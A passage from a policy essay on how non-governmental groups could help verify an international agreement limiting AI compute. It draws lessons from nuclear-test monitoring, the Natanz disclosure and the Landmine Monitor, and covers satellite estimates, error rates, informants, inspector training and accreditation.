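The project affected monitoring more than testing. In 1988 the university consortium and the US Geological Survey took it over with government money. The two governments later named three stations in the Soviet Union that the Americans could use to check the 150-kiloton limit. Two of them, at Obninsk and Arti, came from a network that NRDC and the Academy had agreed on in 1987, as Cochran told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990). NRDC had shown that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments on its territory, but it could not make an American president want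 a ban, and the United States went on testing. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, is therefore too generous in concluding that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003), the group said Natanz was disguised as an anti-desertification project and managed through a front company.

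The Institute for Science and International Security used the exiles' information to find both sites and buy commercial satellite images of them. That December, it published its assessment in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) that Natanz was unlikely to be a plant for making reactor fuel and was most likely a gas centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The assessment was correct. By February 2003 Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings at a pilot plant there, and it planned a much larger plant for over 50,000.

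The exiles may not have discovered the sites themselves. Arms Control Wonk (2006) argues that they passed on second-hand information, and cites a trade journal's report that American officials had briefed other nuclear suppliers in October 2002 on a suspected enrichment plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that many people believe Israeli intelligence supplied the exiles' evidence. The group's later record was uneven. In 2015 it alleged a secret enrichment site in Tehran, and illustrated the claim with a picture of a vault door that critics traced to a safe company's website.

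The institute's images allowed Washington to discuss Natanz openly, even if it learned nothing new from them. CNN showed the images on 12 December, and the next day the State Department's spokesman said that Iran "has been caught constructing a secret underground site", according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The head of the IAEA visited Natanz in February, after Iran had cancelled an earlier visit. The IAEA's investigation eventually led to a formal finding that Iran had broken its obligations.

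### The Landmine Monitor

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires governments to report on their stocks every year, but it created no inspection body. Members can send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of violating it, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, set up the Landmine Monitor in 1998 to fill part of this gap. Its researchers compare official reports with interviews, press accounts and field visits, and publish the results every year.

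The Monitor is good at showing which governments have missed a deadline or left something out of a report. It also records allegations that mines are still in use. In November 2013 Yemen admitted that a violation had occurred in 2011, after journalists and Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, had documented mines laid near the capital. But the Monitor often can't establish who laid a mine, its casualty figures are minimums, and it has to rely largely on governments' own stockpile figures.

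A similar monitor for AI could check whether governments had filed their declarations on time and whether the numbers were consistent with public evidence. It would be much worse at finding violations, because people injured by mines can tell a researcher where it happened, while a concealed cluster may have no visible victims.

### A count that both sides can cite

Negotiators would find it easier to discuss limits on compute if they had a public estimate for each country that both sides accepted as a starting point. Epoch AI's estimates from satellite and sales data come closest. But Epoch AI is American, and most other groups that publish detailed counts are American or British. Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American group's figure for their country, however careful the method.

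The Chinese ministry's total and ChinaTalk's independent estimate were within about 5% of each other in spring 2026, so agreement is possible. Researchers could copy the 1986 arrangement. An American and a Chinese team would each estimate the compute in both countries, using the same unit. They would then publish the reason for every large difference between their estimates, such as different ways of counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

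The Chinese partner would almost certainly have ties to the state, as the Soviet Academy did. The Academy got permission within days because of those ties, but a state can also restrict what its researchers share. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to include the power supply of a data centre. Earlier that year, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Foreign groups should therefore avoid asking people in China to collect information for them. An agreement could reduce the risk by listing the data that researchers in every member country may lawfully gather.

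Groups that work from satellite images depend on the companies that sell them, and on those companies' governments. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images that Washington had bought from the American company Maxar. A group can protect itself by keeping copies of images and buying from companies in several countries. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites, but it covers only systems that member governments use. Negotiators could add a promise not to block commercial images of data centres.

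### Leads that don't expose an informant

An agency can report a hidden cluster without endangering its informant if a private group has found the same building in public images. Officials can then cite the images, much as the State Department did with Natanz. Purchase notices like those that C4ADS collects could serve the same purpose.

Governments would then be tempted to feed secret information to friendly groups and cite the groups' findings as independent confirmation. To guard against this, a group could record why it first looked at each site and tell the verification body in confidence if an official had prompted it. This would not catch every case, because a group may not know where an informant got the information.

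Many leads would turn out to be wrong. A false accusation can drive away a company's customers, increase tension between governments, and expose the group making it to a lawsuit. Groups can reduce these risks by reporting what an image shows, such as "unexplained cooling equipment", rather than alleging a "secret AI project", which an image usually can't support.

Deciding when to publish evidence of a hidden cluster is difficult, because publication would warn the owner. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the manufacturer about 90 days to respond before they publish. A hidden cluster could be gone by then, and asking its owner for an explanation would reveal the search. A group could instead tell only the verification body and publish after perhaps two weeks, whether or not the body had acted.

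### Methods with known error rates

Governments can misuse an uncertain measurement more easily when nobody has explained the uncertainty. In the 1980s the American method for measuring Soviet nuclear tests was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a government that tested at 300 kilotons would have had less than one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or below, and the same chance of a reading above 600, so it couldn't rely on the error to hide a violation.

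They also show how combining methods reduces the error. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor:

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The same formula could apply to independent estimates of a data centre's power from its cooling, its substation and its generators. Combining methods does not reduce an error they all share, such as the wrong correction for Kazakhstan or the wrong guess about which chips are in the building.

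Outside groups could measure such errors by testing methods on sites where someone else already knows whether there is a hidden data centre. If analysts examine 100 buildings with no hidden data centre and raise no false alarms, they can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3% (roughly 3 ÷ 100). In a country with 1,000 similar buildings, that could mean up to about 30 false alarms. Testing how many real sites the analysts miss would require governments to volunteer a few of their own unannounced data centres.

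Publishing a method in full would help people evade it. Anyone who learns that moving fans leave coloured ghosts in satellite images can put a screen over the fans. But if a group keeps everything secret, a rival government can't check its work. The best compromise is probably to publish the method and its error rates while keeping the test sites and the newest clues confidential. Harack and colleagues include a similar principle, "transparent infrastructure; secret test content", among their best practices for verification.

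### Checking the inspectors

Non-governmental groups with their own data could challenge a verification body's judgements when it makes mistakes or serves one side's interests. American technicians reportedly hid listening devices in UNSCOM's equipment, for example. Van der Vink and Paine blame the false charges against the Soviet Union partly on a conflict of interest, because the American institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits.

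Non-governmental groups would be more convincing if they examined their own governments too. NRDC did this when it published evidence of 71 small, unannounced American nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests*. An American group that reported an undeclared cluster in Texas would gain credibility for its next report on Inner Mongolia.

The body would have to release enough information for anyone to judge it. Useful figures include the number of inspections in each country, how often a government refused access, how long inspectors waited and how many suspicions turned out to be unfounded. Independent engineers could also look for backdoors in the inspectors' equipment. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends that several countries jointly audit verification hardware and software.

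Watchdogs have their own interests, starting with their funding. Supporters of the mine ban, including the Norwegian and Canadian governments, have paid for much of the Landmine Monitor's work. AI researchers often depend on the industry or on donors with shares in it. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which OpenAI had already publicised its score. There is no sign that this affected Epoch AI's chip counts, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask who paid for them. Groups that want both negotiating governments to trust them should disclose every large grant and avoid depending on one donor.

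### Trained people

A new body would struggle to find staff. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If the United States and China both reached that limit, and each inspection took ten people two weeks including preparation, the inspections would take 800 person-weeks a year, or about 18 full-time inspectors, not counting visits to declared sites.

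Universities and non-profit groups could train people before an agreement exists. Scientists received this kind of early training in seismology at the Kazakhstan stations, where pairs of Americans took turns working with Soviet colleagues. For AI, it would be especially valuable to train people from countries that both the United States and China trust, because the draft lets either the inspected country or the country requesting the inspection reject inspectors. Analysts who can read satellite images would also need to learn to identify servers, compare serial numbers and preserve evidence.

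### What current proposals give to outsiders

Most proposals concentrate on governments and technology, and leave non-governmental groups a supporting role in research.

IFP's proposed AI Verification Consortium offers non-governmental groups the most. It would bring together AI companies, philanthropists and the US government. Non-profit groups could use its test hardware, which matters because a single modern rack can cost over $3 million. Philanthropists would fund prizes, including a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win money for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would be a good way to find weaknesses in methods for checking declared chips, but it wouldn't test anyone's ability to find an undeclared data centre, a job that IFP assigns to intelligence agencies.

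The draft by Scher and colleagues treats outsiders mainly as individual informants. Researchers, suppliers and employees who report a violation in good faith would be protected from retaliation, and member countries would offer them asylum. The articles on inspections give organisations no right to submit evidence, receive a reply or see a result. A separate list of steps to take now includes funding for trial verification projects that use open sources or satellite data, and for non-governmental programmes to build expertise.

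The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses audits by institutions, checks by cloud companies before they rent out large amounts of compute, and protection for whistleblowers. It assigns no specific task to non-governmental groups. It favours verification hardware partly because it may be hard to find an auditor every party trusts, a problem any non-governmental group would also face.

Harack and colleagues define verification as a process by which member states assess each other's compliance, and treat the choice of institution as an open political question. Outsiders already contribute to this work, as staff of MIRI, the Center for a New American Security and several other non-governmental groups helped write the report.

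### One suspicious site

An invented case shows how these powers would fit together under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A private group notices 24 new cooling units beside a closed aluminium smelter in a member country. Smelters have the heavy power connections that a data centre needs, and the draft's authors suggest inspecting them for that reason. If each unit can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat and the cooling overhead is 1.2, the estimate is:

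IT power = 24 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 30 megawatts

Allowing for an error of 1.4 times either way, the site has 21 to 42 megawatts. The low figure is enough for about 10,000 H100e if the chips are as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus. The high figure is enough for about 50,000 if they are like those at Colossus 2. The group can publish this range or send it to the agreement's technical staff, but it can't enter the site or demand an answer. It can check whether the owner has declared the building only if the staff publish their register.

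Another member government has intercepted an invoice for chips delivered to the same address. It sends the technical staff the address and an approximate number of chips, keeps the invoice secret, and cites the group's images as evidence everyone can discuss. The staff must pass everything they receive to the United States and China, unfiltered, so anyone who gives them a confidential lead should assume that both governments will read it.

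The United States and China also make up the initial Executive Council, which can ask for more information. The host country replies that the smelter is now a Bitcoin mine, which is plausible because Bitcoin mines also use a lot of power and cooling. The group can look for the mining company's accounts or electricity contract and tell the Council whether they fit that explanation. Because the Council's question alerts the owner, who could then start moving chips out, somebody should arrange frequent satellite images before the Council asks it.

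If the answer is unconvincing, any member government can request an inspection, but the private group cannot. The Council must approve the request unanimously. The host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until they enter, officials from a member country may search people and vehicles leaving the site. An analyst from the group could join the inspection team only if both the host and the requesting government had approved them as an inspector.

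If the inspectors find only Bitcoin machines, they report the relevant findings to the Council, but the draft doesn't require anyone to tell the group. Its database could then list an innocent company as suspicious for years, and outsiders couldn't calculate how often the group is wrong. A short public notice that inspectors had found no violation would fix both problems if the group corrected its entry.

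The procedure would be much weaker if the smelter were in the United States or China, because either country could veto an inspection of its own site. Other governments would then have to decide how to interpret the veto, and the group's images might be the only evidence they could all examine.

### Membership, accreditation or independence

| Status | What the group gains | What it gives up | Best use |
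|---|---|---|---|
| Formal member | A seat at meetings and some confidential papers | Freedom to publish what it learns | Advice on rules and methods |
| Accredited supplier | Paid tasks, test data and feedback | Some independence from its customer | Images, analysis and training |
| Fully independent | Control over its subjects and findings | Access to confidential evidence | Public counts and scrutiny of the body |

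The International Labour Organization is a precedent for giving non-governmental groups formal membership, since delegates of employers and workers vote there alongside governments. Those delegates represent large groups that the organisation's rules directly affect, but a think tank that counts data centres has no comparable constituency. Governments would probably argue for years about which groups deserved a seat. For example, China could nominate groups that its government controls, and the United States could object to all of them.

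Accreditation would be easier to agree on because it can depend on test results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples to designated laboratories, which must keep passing regular proficiency tests. An AI verification body could similarly test image analysts on sites whose details it already knew, and send each real case to at least two groups in different countries. An accredited group might still soften its criticism to keep a contract, so the body should publish the test scores and let an independent panel decide who loses accreditation.

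Full independence is best suited to groups that publish their own counts or scrutinise the verification body. NRDC could contradict American officials because it didn't work for them, and the Landmine Monitor can criticise governments that help fund it because those governments don't control its text. Independent groups can also start work before any treaty exists. But governments can ignore them or make their work much harder, as the Reagan administration did with its visa rules.

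The most workable arrangement is to accredit some groups, leave others independent, and bar any group from both selling analysis to the body and grading its performance. Independent groups should have one formal right, to submit evidence and receive a dated reply on whether the body has closed the case. The reply would reveal little, but it would let outsiders measure how quickly the body acts and how often their own leads are wrong.
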